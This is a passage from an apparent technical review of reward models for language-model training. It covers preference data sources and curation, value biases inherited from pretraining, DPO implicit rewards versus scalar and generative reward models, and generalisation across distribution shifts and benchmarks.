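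Votes on public forums make much larger datasets possible. For *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) collected about 15 million pairs of answers from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and treated the answer with more net votes as the preferred one. They trained Qwen models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on each pair once and measured the Bradley–Terry loss on 12 test sets from other sources.

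More data helped models of every size detect planted flaws, such as a factual error or a polished answer that missed the question. The 1.5-billion-parameter model didn't improve on any of the six tests with checkable answers. The 7-billion-parameter model improved slightly on two and got worse on some of the harder ones, while the 72-billion-parameter model improved throughout. Votes record which answer people preferred but not why, so a model presumably needs enough knowledge from pretraining to learn that correctness was the reason.

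On three tests of subjective preference, labelled by users of Chatbot Arena (a public site for comparing chatbots), trained annotators and GPT-4, more data brought no lasting improvement at any model size. Style partly explains this. Early in training, the model was right on 82 per cent of the pairs where voters preferred the longer answer, but on only 57 per cent where they preferred the shorter one. Accuracy on the second group then slowly rose, and the model's scores came to depend less on length and formatting. This hurt accuracy on the Chatbot Arena and GPT-4 tests, where labels are sensitive to style.

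After Wang, Lin and colleagues adjusted for length and formatting, the largest model did better than the 7-billion-parameter one on most of the subjective tests, but training on more pairs still didn't help. They suspect that other forum preferences also conflict with those in the tests, which seems likely because people who vote on technical answers are a specific group with their own aims.

Training on the forum data first still helped when the model was then trained on other preferences. Wang, Lin and colleagues fine-tuned the 72-billion-parameter model on about 7,000 comparisons from HelpSteer2, the predecessor of HelpSteer3, with and without the earlier forum training. The forum training raised accuracy on a mathematics test from 69.9 to 77.2 per cent, and on Chatbot Arena preferences from 64.8 to 66.7 per cent. With 800,000 comparisons for fine-tuning, the gains shrank to 3.7 and 0.8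 percentage points.

The topic of the comparisons sometimes made surprisingly little difference. In an earlier test with 800,000 pairs, a model trained only on StackExchange's mathematics board predicted Chatbot Arena preferences 62.9 per cent of the time, against 62.8 per cent for a model trained on all of StackExchange's boards. Both scores are low, but their similarity suggests that training on comparisons partly teaches a model to use knowledge it already has.

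### Why the choice of data matters

Adding more comparisons can do almost nothing to improve a reward model if nobody checks them. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, gathered 40 million preference pairs, mostly from public datasets, and kept 26 million for their main models. In a test on an early version of the collection, adding 12 million unchecked pairs didn't improve on the model they started with. With checked pairs, performance kept rising as they added data. About 290,000 checked pairs were enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to score higher on average across six benchmarks than the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters.

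The team began by checking about a million pairs over eight rounds. People labelled a small set carefully, and the team tested the current reward model on it. For each pair the model got wrong, the team retrieved eight similar unchecked pairs. For each pair it got right, they retrieved fewer, and the number fell as the model's confidence rose (four at a predicted probability of 0.6, one at 0.9). Several language models then labelled the retrieved pairs, with similar human-labelled pairs in their prompts as examples.

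The remaining tens of millions of pairs received no new human labels. The team kept a pair if the best current reward model agreed with its existing label, and otherwise used the language models to judge it. They also trained a separate reward model on only the human-checked data and used it to filter pairs. Reversing the labels of rejected pairs and adding them back improved the results further, which suggests that many of the original labels were wrong by the benchmarks' standard.

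The best of the main models matched 77.3 per cent of Chatbot Arena preferences, compared with 64.2 per cent for the best earlier open reward models that the team tested. The flat subjective results in *WorldPM* therefore don't show that subjective preferences can't be learned from more data. However, the Skywork collection drew on more than 40 public sources, so part of its advantage may come from data that more closely resembles the test.

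Adding carefully labelled data can also reduce accuracy if the labellers had different priorities. Wang, Zeng and colleagues trained the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model on different parts of HelpSteer3 and tested it on RM-Bench, which measures how often a reward model chooses correct answers over flawed ones written in various styles. Training on the 8,063 multilingual comparisons gave 82.4 per cent accuracy, while training on the whole dataset, which is five times as large, gave 78.5 per cent. The model trained on the English parts relied more on length. When the correct answer was concise, a verbose wrong answer reduced that model's accuracy from 84.6 to 59.8 per cent, but reduced the multilingual model's only from 84.7 to 78.3 per cent.

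The English-trained reward model nonetheless produced the better policy. Optimising a Llama policy against it raised the policy's score on Arena Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests, from 62.4 to 87.0. The multilingual reward model raised it only to 69.8. A language model scores the responses on Arena Hard, so the difference may partly reflect that judge's stylistic biases, but RM-Bench accuracy did not predict which reward model would raise the score more.

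The code comparisons were also a poor fit for their test. On the coding part of JudgeBench, which tests whether a model can recognise correct answers, a model trained only on code comparisons scored 54.8 per cent, while one trained only on science and mathematics comparisons scored 66.7 per cent. HelpSteer3's annotators were told to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness, but JudgeBench counts only correctness.

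### Labels from language models

Liu, Zeng and colleagues also compared human and AI checking in one round of their process. Filtering new pairs with language models alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, which could easily be chance. Human checking raised it by 2.3 points. Giving the language models similar human-labelled examples raised the score 0.9 points above what they achieved alone.

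The human advantage depended heavily on the help people received. In a second experiment, labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers improved the starting model by 0.4 points. The gain rose to 1.1 points when annotators also had a language model's notes on what the user wanted and how to judge the answers, and to 3.2 when they could also use search engines and advanced language models. Each method used a different sample of pairs, and the samples alone could produce differences of up to 0.6 points, so the smallest gain may be noise. These results support using human judgement with good tools, but give little reason to prefer unaided people to language models.

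AI labels can be consistent but wrong. Cleanlab flagged only 6 per cent of the labels in UltraFeedback, a large dataset labelled by GPT-4. If a labeller always rewards confident language, its labels are predictable, so a classifier will rarely flag them, and a reward model trained on them will learn the same preference. More labels from the same source won't remove this kind of error. Wang, Zeng and colleagues note that GPT-4 tends to prefer its own answers and those of models trained to resemble it, and that it agrees with only 86 per cent of the labels in RewardBench, another reward model benchmark.

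There is less evidence for specialist subjects. Wang, Zeng and colleagues recruited annotators with relevant degrees, software experience or fluency in the language concerned. They knew of no evidence on how well a language model acting as a specialist compares with a real one. They point out that leading AI companies still hire human specialists. This suggests that the companies value specialists' labels, but it doesn't show how much better those labels are than a model's.

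### Whose answers people compare

To limit distribution shift, developers prefer comparisons between answers from the policy they intend to train or a closely related model. Lambert notes that different models write in different ways.

For example, a weak model's summaries of the Reddit post might differ mainly in whether they mention the date. Comparisons between them would train the reward model to give higher scores for coverage. A stronger policy might always mention the date, the beach and both questions, so its summaries would differ only in tone or a small inaccuracy. Policy optimisation depends on those differences, but the old comparisons may contain little information about them.

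Direct evidence that this improves the reward model is limited. Lambert writes that on-policy data is important for effective RLHF, citing *RewardBench 2*, which he co-wrote, but he also writes that the need for it "is not well documented". He points to early versions of Claude and to Llama 2, whose developers ran several stages of RLHF. These examples are suggestive, but later stages also had more data and better starting policies.

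HelpSteer3 shows that comparisons of other models' answers can work well. Its answers came from 17 models, none from the Llama family, yet the reward model trained on its English comparisons greatly improved a Llama policy. The reward model started from the same Llama model as the policy, which may have helped. A proper test would compare two reward models trained from the same network, on the same prompts and with equally careful labels, that differ only in the source of the answers.

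### What the starting model brings

The pretrained network also affects which answers score highly. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading open reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They asked 54 variants of questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and compared how the models ranked possible one-word answers. They used a psychology dictionary that separates words about individual achievement and freedom (agency) from words about love and relationships (communion).

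The Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed for the question about the worst thing. The effect size was 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations, which psychologists usually call small to medium. On average, the Gemma models' ten highest-scoring words included five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama models' included 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words. Even two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preference data differed, with variations of "Love" scoring highest for Gemma and variations of "Freedom" for Llama.

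Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the probabilities that the underlying language models gave to these words, before and after instruction tuning. They also compared Llama and Gemma models ranging from 1 to 70 billion parameters. In all 21 pairings, Llama favoured "Freedom" over "Love" relative to Gemma, and the gap mostly grew with model size.

To check that training methods weren't responsible, they trained their own reward models from a 3-billion-parameter Llama and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma, using identical data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons from Skywork's earlier dataset, the gap was widest at the start, narrowed over roughly the first third of training and then persisted. They repeated the experiment with 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons from another dataset. More data reduced the gap, and about 100,000 comparisons largely removed it.

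That number applies only to these two models and this pair of values. A reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen favoured communion even more strongly than the Gemma one, and it still differed from the Llama model at the largest data size. Another Llama and Gemma pair, trained by other researchers, still differed markedly after more than 630,000 comparisons. Those researchers used a regulariser that preserves the original network's ability to generate text, which may also have preserved its biases. Christian and colleagues trained their models with low-rank adaptation, which restricts how far the weights can change, so full training might remove more of the bias with the same data.

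General preference datasets probably contain few comparisons in which the preferred answer depends on love or freedom. Training on which code runs or which summary is more complete affects scores related to love or freedom only indirectly, through features the answers share, so much of the original ranking can remain.

The KL penalty doesn't correct this bias, because the starting policy may share it if it comes from the same family as the reward model. A starting policy that already favours "Freedom" would then also receive a higher reward for it. Christian and colleagues measured reward scores for very short answers and didn't train policies, so it is unclear how much the bias would change the longer answers that people read.

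## Scalar scores, implicit rewards and written judgements

The reward models described so far use a scalar head. The same pretrained network and comparisons can produce a reward in two other ways. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy directly on the comparisons, and the change in the policy's probabilities serves as the reward. A generative reward model writes an assessment that ends in a score or a verdict.

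| Form | Input | Output | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar head | A prompt and one answer | One number | One pass through one network |
| Implicit reward (DPO) | A prompt and one answer | One number, from the probabilities of two policies | One pass through each policy |
| Written judgement | A prompt and one answer, or two answers to compare | Text ending in a score or verdict | One pass over the input, then one step per token written |

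### The reward implied by a policy

DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, starts from the optimal policy under the KL-penalised objective. Written with the constant Z(x) that makes its probabilities sum to one, this is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_0(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

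The last term would be very hard to compute, since it involves every possible answer. But it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry model. DPO puts the policy in training, π, in place of π* and minimises the usual loss:

$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

The resulting policy can both answer prompts and score answers. Its score for an answer, β log(π/π₀), is called the implicit reward. Like a scalar head's score, it can't be used to rank answers to different prompts.

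A language model's log-probability for an answer and the implicit reward are both sums over tokens. If β is 0.05 and the fuller summary of the Reddit post should score 0.8 more than the thinner one, their log-ratios must differ by 16. If the fuller summary has 50 tokens and accounts for the whole difference, training must make each token about 1.4 times as likely, on average, as it was under the starting policy. A scalar head can represent the same preference by changing how it weighs a single representation of the finished summary.

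### How well implicit rewards carry over

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, compared scalar and implicit reward models built from Gemma and Mistral models with 2 or 7 billion parameters. They trained each reward model on one of three preference datasets, then tested it on held-out pairs from that dataset and on pairs from the others. The scalar model was more accurate in 52 per cent of experiments on held-out pairs from the training dataset and in 95 per cent of those on the other datasets. They report that the implicit reward's accuracy fell by 3 per cent on average under distribution shift, and by 7 per cent at most.

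The scalar head also kept its lead when only the prompts changed (from Reddit posts to news articles) or only the model that wrote the answers changed. Each reward model then labelled new answers from a Gemma policy over two further iterations of DPO. The policy's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 rose from 10.1 to 13.9 per cent with the scalar head and to 11.1 per cent with the implicit reward.

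Lin and colleagues used the same data and base models for both forms of reward, but they trained the scalar heads for one pass over the data at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ and the DPO policies for two passes at 1 × 10⁻⁶. They chose these settings through a search, which is reasonable for finding out what works in practice, but the difference in training leaves some doubt about whether the form of the reward caused the gap.

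Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, went further in isolating the cause by training both forms from the same six models, of 1 to 8 billion parameters, with the same data and loss. Their results were similar across several learning rates and values of β. The table gives average accuracy in per cent. UltraFeedback covers general chat, and RewardMATH contains correct and incorrect solutions to mathematical problems.

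| Training data | Test data | Scalar head | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Held-out UltraFeedback | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| UltraFeedback | The same answers, paraphrased or translated | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| RewardMATH | Held-out RewardMATH | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| RewardMATH | Mathematics from another benchmark | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

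The scalar head was much better when the wording changed but the kind of task didn't, while the implicit reward was 10 points better when models trained on chat had to judge mathematics and code. In the last row both are close to guessing, so we can learn little from it. The claim that implicit rewards generalise worse is therefore too broad. Lin and colleagues tested chat, summaries and questions answered from the web, and they say they left out code and reasoning.

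### Why wording matters more to an implicit reward

Razin and colleagues traced the difference to how one training step changes the scores of answers outside the training data. With a scalar head, the step raises the scores of answers whose representations resemble the preferred answer's more than the rejected one's. These usually include paraphrases of the preferred answer, because pretrained networks tend to give similar representations to texts with similar meanings.

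With an implicit reward, a training step makes particular tokens more likely. The probabilities of all possible next tokens sum to one, so if "yes" becomes more likely at some position, other words, such as "certainly", become less likely there. A paraphrase can therefore lose reward even though it means the same as the preferred answer.

They tested this with prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement. They wrote four answers that agree, such as "A truthful reply is yes", and four that disagree, and trained four small models to prefer agreement. Both the scalar heads and the implicit rewards ranked these answers perfectly. On paraphrases such as "My response would be certainly", the scalar heads were still right every time, but the implicit rewards were right only about 2 per cent of the time, far worse than guessing. Training had made them rank reworded disagreement above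 reworded agreement.

This is an extreme case, with eight fixed answers and 50 passes over the data, but a theorem supports the same conclusion. If the network's representations are fixed and every training answer is a single token, an implicit reward stays at exactly 50 per cent accuracy on pairs of tokens that never appeared as training answers. Training changes only the output weights of the tokens in the comparisons, so the difference in reward between two unseen tokens stays at zero. A scalar head can still rank them correctly if the representations separate good answers from bad.

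Razin and colleagues also ruled out two simpler causes of the gap. It remained when they trained scalar heads on the representations of every token in the answer, and when they removed the starting policy from the implicit reward. These checks and the matched training make sensitivity to wording the best-established difference among the three forms of reward model. This sensitivity doesn't explain why implicit rewards did better on mathematics and code after training on chat, which the paper leaves open.

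### Why train a separate reward model at all

A separate reward model gets all its information about human preferences from the comparisons and the pretrained network. During policy optimisation, it ranks new answers that no person has judged. DPO trains the policy on the same comparisons in one stage, so adding a second stage, in which the policy is optimised against a reward model, might seem to waste computation.

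*All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, an anonymous submission to the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, proves that DPO and the two-stage method reach the same policies if three conditions hold: the reward models and policies can represent the same set of reward functions, the policies can represent the best solutions, and training finds the exact optimum.

The two-stage method did better in the paper's experiment. After DPO on the Reddit comparisons, a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model wrote summaries that GPT-4o preferred to human-written ones 49.7 per cent of the time. A second pass over the same data raised this to 52.2 per cent. The two-stage method instead trained a scalar reward model on those comparisons and used it to rank 25 new summaries of each post from the DPO policy. The best and worst summaries of each post formed a new comparison, and further DPO training on these raised the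 win rate to 59.3 per cent. The loss function and hyperparameters were the same throughout, so the better result must come from the new comparisons.

The proposed explanation is that recognising a good summary is simpler than writing one. A policy has to choose each token while accounting for everything that might follow, whereas a scalar head scores only the finished text. Neural networks tend to need fewer examples to learn simpler functions, so a limited set of comparisons may be enough to learn a decent scoring rule but not enough to learn directly how to write. Policy optimisation then finds the policy that the rule implies. This step adds computation but no information, and it restricts the search to policies that are optimal for some simple rule.

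Some of the evidence fits this explanation well. A reward model with 1.4 billion parameters was almost as good at picking summaries from a 6.9-billion-parameter policy as one of the policy's own size. If the explanation is right, a separate reward model should stop helping when writing is as easy as scoring. When summaries were two words long, using one raised the win rate only from 21.9 to 23.2 per cent.

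A second test is less convincing. The labels came from ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a reference summary that neither model could see, and the extra stage brought no improvement (0.352, against 0.354 before it). The paper's explanation is that scoring had become as complicated as writing, since both would require the hidden reference. But a reward model that can't see the reference will probably score summaries inaccurately, and so wouldn't help the policy however hard the summaries were to write.

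*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* also uses its hypothesis to explain why implicit rewards are less accurate. In its tests, scalar heads assigned higher probability to held-out labels than DPO did and picked better summaries in best-of-25. This comparison is weaker than Razin and colleagues' because the scalar heads trained at ten times DPO's learning rate.

Razin and colleagues dispute the explanation. They trained an implicit reward model and one with a scalar head to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, routes that visit every point of a graph once and return to the start. Finding such a route is believed to be very hard in general, though checking one is easy. The implicit reward was right on 99.3 per cent of test pairs, slightly more than the scalar head, although its policy never produced a valid route.

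They also prove that a policy can rank correct answers above wrong ones while making correct answers at most e^(δ/β) times as likely as they were under the starting policy, where δ is the score margin. With δ = 0.1 and β = 0.01, the limit is about 22,000. If the starting policy finds a correct answer once in a trillion attempts, the trained policy would find one at most about once in 45 million.

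This is strong evidence against the claim that implicit reward models are less accurate because they must learn to write. But the difficulty of writing may still explain why policies trained with a separate reward model do better, as Razin and colleagues accept, because ranking answers well is different from producing good ones. The evidence for that explanation is fairly good on Reddit summaries, but it comes mostly from one family of small models and from GPT-4o's judgements.

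### Judgements in writing

In the simplest generative reward model, developers ask a language model whether an answer is good and use the probability of the single word "Yes" as the score. Razin and colleagues found that this form, like a scalar head, was more robust to rewording than an implicit reward.

More elaborate versions write out their reasoning before giving a judgement. This gives the model more computation for each judgement and lets it list an answer's claims, check them, and refer back to its findings when it decides. Some models score one answer at a time, while others pick the better of two, like the reasoning model in *Omni-Reward* (2025), which covers images and other media as well as text.

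Human comparisons record which answer was preferred but usually include no written assessment to imitate, so developers use reinforcement learning to train reward models that write judgements. In *Omni-Reward*, the model writes an explanation and a verdict, and is trained with GRPO, receiving a reward when the verdict matches the label. RM-R1 (2025) first learns to imitate reasoning written by stronger models and then trains on the correctness of its verdicts. DeepSeek-GRM (2025) writes principles suited to the prompt, uses them to critique each answer, and gives each answer a numerical score. Its training reward depends on whether those scores rank the right answer first.

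Rewarding a model only for ranking two answers correctly discards the probabilities that make the Bradley–Terry loss informative, because the reward is the same whether the preferred answer scores slightly or much higher. *Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling* (2025) restores these probabilities by treating the reasoning as an unobserved variable. The model writes reasoning and a score for each answer, and the method averages the likelihood of the human label over the reasoning the model might have written. The paper reports more stable training and better results than earlier methods on several benchmarks.

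Another weakness is that guessing between two answers gives the right verdict half the time. If six of eight sampled judgements name the right answer, GRPO gives all six the same advantage of about 0.58, including any whose reasoning was nonsense. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a model comparing two answers about the causes of the French Revolution. The model picked the right answer and praised its structure, but called both answers factually correct. The human annotator had preferred that answer because the other was inaccurate.

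One study measured how often models reach a correct verdict with a faulty critique by comparing their critiques with those that annotators wrote for HelpSteer3. Among correct verdicts, the critique failed to match the human one in 26 per cent of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 44 per cent for a 7-billion-parameter RM-R1 model. On mathematical problems, correct answers with faulty reasoning were very rare. The figures for critiques are probably too high, since a critique may identify a real flaw that the annotator didn't mention. A language model judged whether the critiques matched, and the team checked its accuracy on only 49 examples.

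Their remedy is to reward the critique as well as the verdict:

$$R = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the format is invalid} \\ 0 & \text{if the verdict is wrong} \\ 1 & \text{if only the verdict is right} \\ 1 + \lambda & \text{if the critique also matches the human one} \end{cases}$$

where λ is between 0 and 1. A critique matches if it shares enough of the annotator's main points without adding many others. Most preference datasets contain no written critiques, so for these a second network, updated as training proceeds, estimates the bonus.

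With the same data and training settings, the critique bonus raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on all seven tests and increased the average from 61.6 to 63.4 per cent. (The paper prints the second average as 64.8, but its seven results average 63.4.) The team then trained a policy against each version of the model. Averaged over four language-model judges, the policy trained with the bonus won 52 per cent of comparisons with the other policy and lost 39 per cent, and its answers were shorter. The modest gain in accuracy came with a larger gain in the policy, but this was shown only for one small model and 100 training steps.

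### Repeated sampling and cost

A scalar head gives the same answer the same score every time, but a generative model can write several judgements of it. Developers can take a majority vote of the verdicts or, as with DeepSeek-GRM, add up the scores. The total also distinguishes between answers more finely than a single score on a short scale.

Voting helps on pairs that the model usually gets right and hurts on pairs that it usually gets wrong. If each judgement is independently right 70 per cent of the time, a majority of five is right 84 per cent of the time. If each is right only 40 per cent of the time because the model has a bias, such as favouring confident answers, a majority of five is right just 32 per cent of the time. Taking more samples doesn't correct this kind of consistent mistake, so the overall gain depends on how many pairs are of each kind.

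Another way to use more computation is to sample more answers from the policy. Wang, Wang and colleagues drew eight answers to each problem and had a generative model choose one through a tournament. On a set of coding problems, taking one answer at random gave a success rate of 77 per cent. The rate was 86 per cent when the model trained on critiques chose the answer, and 75 per cent when the model trained only on verdicts chose it.

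Written judgements add considerable computation during policy optimisation. A model with a scalar head scores eight answers to one prompt in eight forward passes and generates no text. If each judgement takes 500 tokens, a generative model that scores each answer separately writes 4,000 tokens, or 20,000 if it samples five judgements per answer. It must also write each judgement one token at a time.

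A model that only compares pairs needs a way to turn its verdicts into scores. Judging every pair among eight answers takes 28 comparisons. Wang, Wang and colleagues used a double-elimination tournament, in which an answer drops out after two losses. For eight answers this takes 14 or 15 comparisons, or at least 7,000 tokens if each comparison takes 500. Generating text also takes up most of the time spent training such a model. In their 7-billion-parameter runs without critiques, it took 95 of the 156 seconds in each step.

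### Whether written judgements generalise better

Wang, Wang and colleagues describe generative reward models as more robust and accurate than scalar ones, and argue that they improve more with size. In their results, scalar models with 8 billion parameters averaged 66 to 69 per cent across the seven tests, and one with 70 billion averaged 72 per cent. Their generative model averaged 63 per cent with 7 billion parameters and 73 per cent with 32 billion.

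These numbers don't isolate the effect of the reward's form, because the models also differed in other ways. The scalar models started from Llama and the generative ones from Qwen, and they came from different developers with different training data. The 70-billion-parameter scalar model isn't a larger version of any of the smaller ones. The generative model had also trained on comparisons from HelpSteer3, which supplied one of the seven tests.

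Even the generative model's improvement with size may have little to do with its reward training. The team started from Qwen models that DeepSeek had already trained to imitate a reasoning model, and these could act as judges without reward training. Their average score rose from 52 per cent at 7 billion parameters to 67 per cent at 32 billion, a larger increase than that of the reward-trained versions.

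## Accuracy on unfamiliar prompts, answers and raters

Developers usually test a reward model on comparisons held back from training. These have the same kinds of prompts, the same answering models and the same labellers as the training data. Any of the three can change once the reward model is in use.

### Four kinds of shift

Suppose a reward model was trained on a small model's summaries of Reddit posts about relationships, judged by labellers who valued full coverage. The table gives an example of each shift it might later face.

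| What changes | Example |
|---|---|
| The prompts | Reddit posts about money problems |
| The model that writes the answers | Summaries by a much larger model, which rarely leaves anything out |
| The domain | Python functions, which have to run correctly |
| The people whose preferences count | Readers who want a single sentence |

Several of these shifts often happen together. Policy optimisation also changes the answers as training goes on, which the next section covers.

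Better generalisation can't solve the problem of a change of raters, because the right label for the same text can differ between raters. A scalar reward model can serve both the original and new raters only if its input includes information about what each group wants.

### Measuring the gap

The generalisation gap is the difference between a reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons from its training distribution and its accuracy on comparisons from a shifted one:

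$$\text{gap} = A_{\text{training}} - A_{\text{shifted}}$$

In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on one preference dataset and tested them, without adaptation, on others in the same broad category. They used three datasets about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. The table shows the accuracy, in per cent, of 8-billion-parameter Llama models trained on the original labels of the helpfulness datasets. The middle dataset contains Bai and colleagues' helpfulness comparisons.

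| Trained on | Tested on HelpSteer3 | Tested on Bai and colleagues | Tested on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 79.3 | 61.0 | 73.5 |
| Bai and colleagues | 67.8 | 72.6 | 71.5 |
| UltraFeedback | 71.3 | 64.7 | 77.3 |

The model trained on HelpSteer3 is 18.4 points less accurate on the comparisons of Bai and colleagues than on HelpSteer3's own test data. Some of that gap is not due to poor transfer, since even the model trained on those comparisons gets only 72.6 per cent of them right. HelpSteer3 may be easier to predict, because its creators removed the ratings that disagreed most. On the comparisons of Bai and colleagues, the HelpSteer3 model is 11.7 points less accurate than the model trained on them.

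A reward model can score higher on an unfamiliar dataset than on held-out data from its training source, which makes the gap negative. A Llama model trained on the harmlessness comparisons of Bai and colleagues scored 72.5 per cent on held-out comparisons from the same source and 92.6 per cent on PKU-SafeRLHF, another safety dataset. The gap of −20 points mostly reflects how much easier PKU-SafeRLHF is.

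Le and colleagues therefore also compared each model with one trained on the test data's own source. Across 24 transfers with original labels, the average loss in accuracy was 5.2 points. From their results, the average works out at 8.4 points for helpfulness and 2.0 for harmlessness. In all four transfers to PKU-SafeRLHF, though, models trained on another dataset did better than the model trained on PKU-SafeRLHF.

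The four largest losses, of 11.6 to 13.9 points, were all between HelpSteer3 and the helpfulness comparisons of Bai and colleagues. These datasets differ in many ways. HelpSteer3's preferred answers average 389 tokens rather than 56, its prompts are more than three times as long, and its annotators gave graded ratings instead of a simple choice. Le and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment can't separate the effects of these differences. That would require changing one thing at a time, as Lin and colleagues did when they changed only the prompts or only the model that wrote the answers.

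### Learning from a weaker model's labels

People may eventually have to supervise models on tasks that they can't judge reliably. Researchers study a stand-in for this problem called weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a larger model learns from a small model's labels. Le and colleagues trained a small reward model, the teacher, on the original labels for half of each dataset. The teacher then gave a preference probability for each pair in the other half, and a larger model, the student, learned from those probabilities alone. The table gives the percentage accuracy of a 1-billion-parameter Llama teacher and 8-billion-parameter students, all trained on HelpSteer3.

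| Reward model | HelpSteer3 | Bai and colleagues | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small teacher | 74.0 | 53.0 | 63.9 |
| Student | 75.7 | 54.4 | 68.7 |
| Student with a penalty on changed representations | 77.6 | 61.2 | 71.8 |
| Large model trained on original labels | 79.3 | 61.0 | 73.5 |

The ordinary student beat its teacher on all three tests, but on the comparisons of Bai and colleagues it was only about 4 points better than guessing. Le and colleagues rightly conclude that success on the training distribution can hide failure elsewhere, but weak labels contribute less to the problem than the shift in distribution does. Averaged over all 24 transfers, the shift lowered accuracy by 5.2 points even with the original labels, and using the teacher's labels lowered it by only another 1.15 points.

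Their remedy adds a penalty when training moves the network's internal representations of the answers away from those of the pretrained model. This reduced the extra drop in accuracy from weak labels to 0.23 points, and training took about 14 per cent longer in the run they measured. The result fits the earlier evidence that much of a reward model's knowledge comes from pretraining, though the penalty might also preserve the pretrained network's biases. The penalty didn't work everywhere. A Qwen student trained with it on HelpSteer3 scored 56.8 per cent on the comparisons of Bai and colleagues, below its small teacher's 59.4.

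### What fixed test sets show

*RewardBench* (2024) was the first widely used benchmark for reward models. Each item has a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected one, and covers chat, reasoning or safety. A reward model gets an item right if it scores the preferred answer higher, so guessing would get 50 per cent right.

According to Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, many of the chat pairs used answers from existing chatbot benchmarks, with hand-checked labels. Each coding pair contained a correct program and one with a bug, and safety pairs tested whether the reward model preferred a refusal when one was appropriate. Frick and colleagues object that benchmarks often create the rejected answer by damaging a good one or altering the prompt, so the mistakes may be unlike those a policy makes during training.

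*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to *RewardBench*, with 1,865 prompts. About 70 per cent are unpublished requests that people had sent to chatbots. In five of the six domains, the reward model has to score the one right answer above three wrong ones, so guessing would get 25 per cent right. The table shows how the team obtained the wrong answers, and the scores of two models: an 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 model, which had the best average in the paper, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general language model from Google, acting as a judge.

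| Domain | Wrong answers | Skywork | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | Contain errors that two language models both identified | 84.6 | 75.5 |
| Precise instructions | Break a rule that a program can check, such as avoiding the letter "u" | 66.3 | 61.9 |
| Mathematics | Reach a wrong result, which the team checked by hand | 77.6 | 89.8 |
| Safety | Comply with a request that the model should refuse | 96.7 | 88.1 |
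| Focus | Answer a slightly different question | 98.4 | 80.5 |
| Ties | Are wrong, on questions with several right answers | 81.2 | 81.1 |
| Average | | 84.1 | 79.5 |

The Ties domain uses questions such as "Name a color of the rainbow". The reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one. It also gets credit if the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones. If "red" scored far above "green", policy optimisation would push the policy strongly away from answering "green", though both are correct.

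Malik and colleagues report that leading models scored about 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench. Much of this drop could come from the format alone. Suppose a reward model prefers the right answer to any given wrong one 90 per cent of the time, or at odds of 9 to 1. Under the Plackett–Luce model, it picks the right answer out of four with probability 9/(9 + 1 + 1 + 1), or 75 per cent, which is 15 points lower even though the individual comparisons are no harder.

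Malik and colleagues also suggest that other developers' reward models may have fitted the old benchmark too closely. The team trained 120 reward models of its own, and the scores of these models agreed more closely between the two benchmarks than those of the outside models.

In their own models, accuracy in each domain also depended on the training data. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on 270,000 comparisons labelled by GPT-4o scored 75.4 per cent on factuality and 76.2 on focus. Trained instead on about 80,000 comparisons from an earlier Skywork collection, it scored 62.5 and 92.3. Combining the two datasets kept most of both advantages, with scores of 74.3 and 90.7. In mathematics, the starting model mattered more. The best reward models built on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 71.6 per cent, slightly above one built on a Llama model ten times the size.

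A single average can therefore hide a serious weakness. On a separate test by Frick and colleagues, a 7-billion-parameter reward model called InternLM2 ranked correct mathematical answers above incorrect ones 73 per cent of the time. For computer programs, it did so only 44 per cent of the time, which is worse than guessing.

### Different preferences for the same task

The earlier benchmarks mostly assume that one answer is better for everyone. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested whether reward models adjust their scores when the prompt describes a different preference. For each of 1,097 tasks, language models wrote four answers that differed in formality, length, technical detail, objectivity and structure, then wrote a separate prompt to suit each answer. For example, one task is to explain what armed robbery is. A terse, formal answer suits a request for a precise legal definition, while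 a chatty one suits a safety workshop for teenagers.

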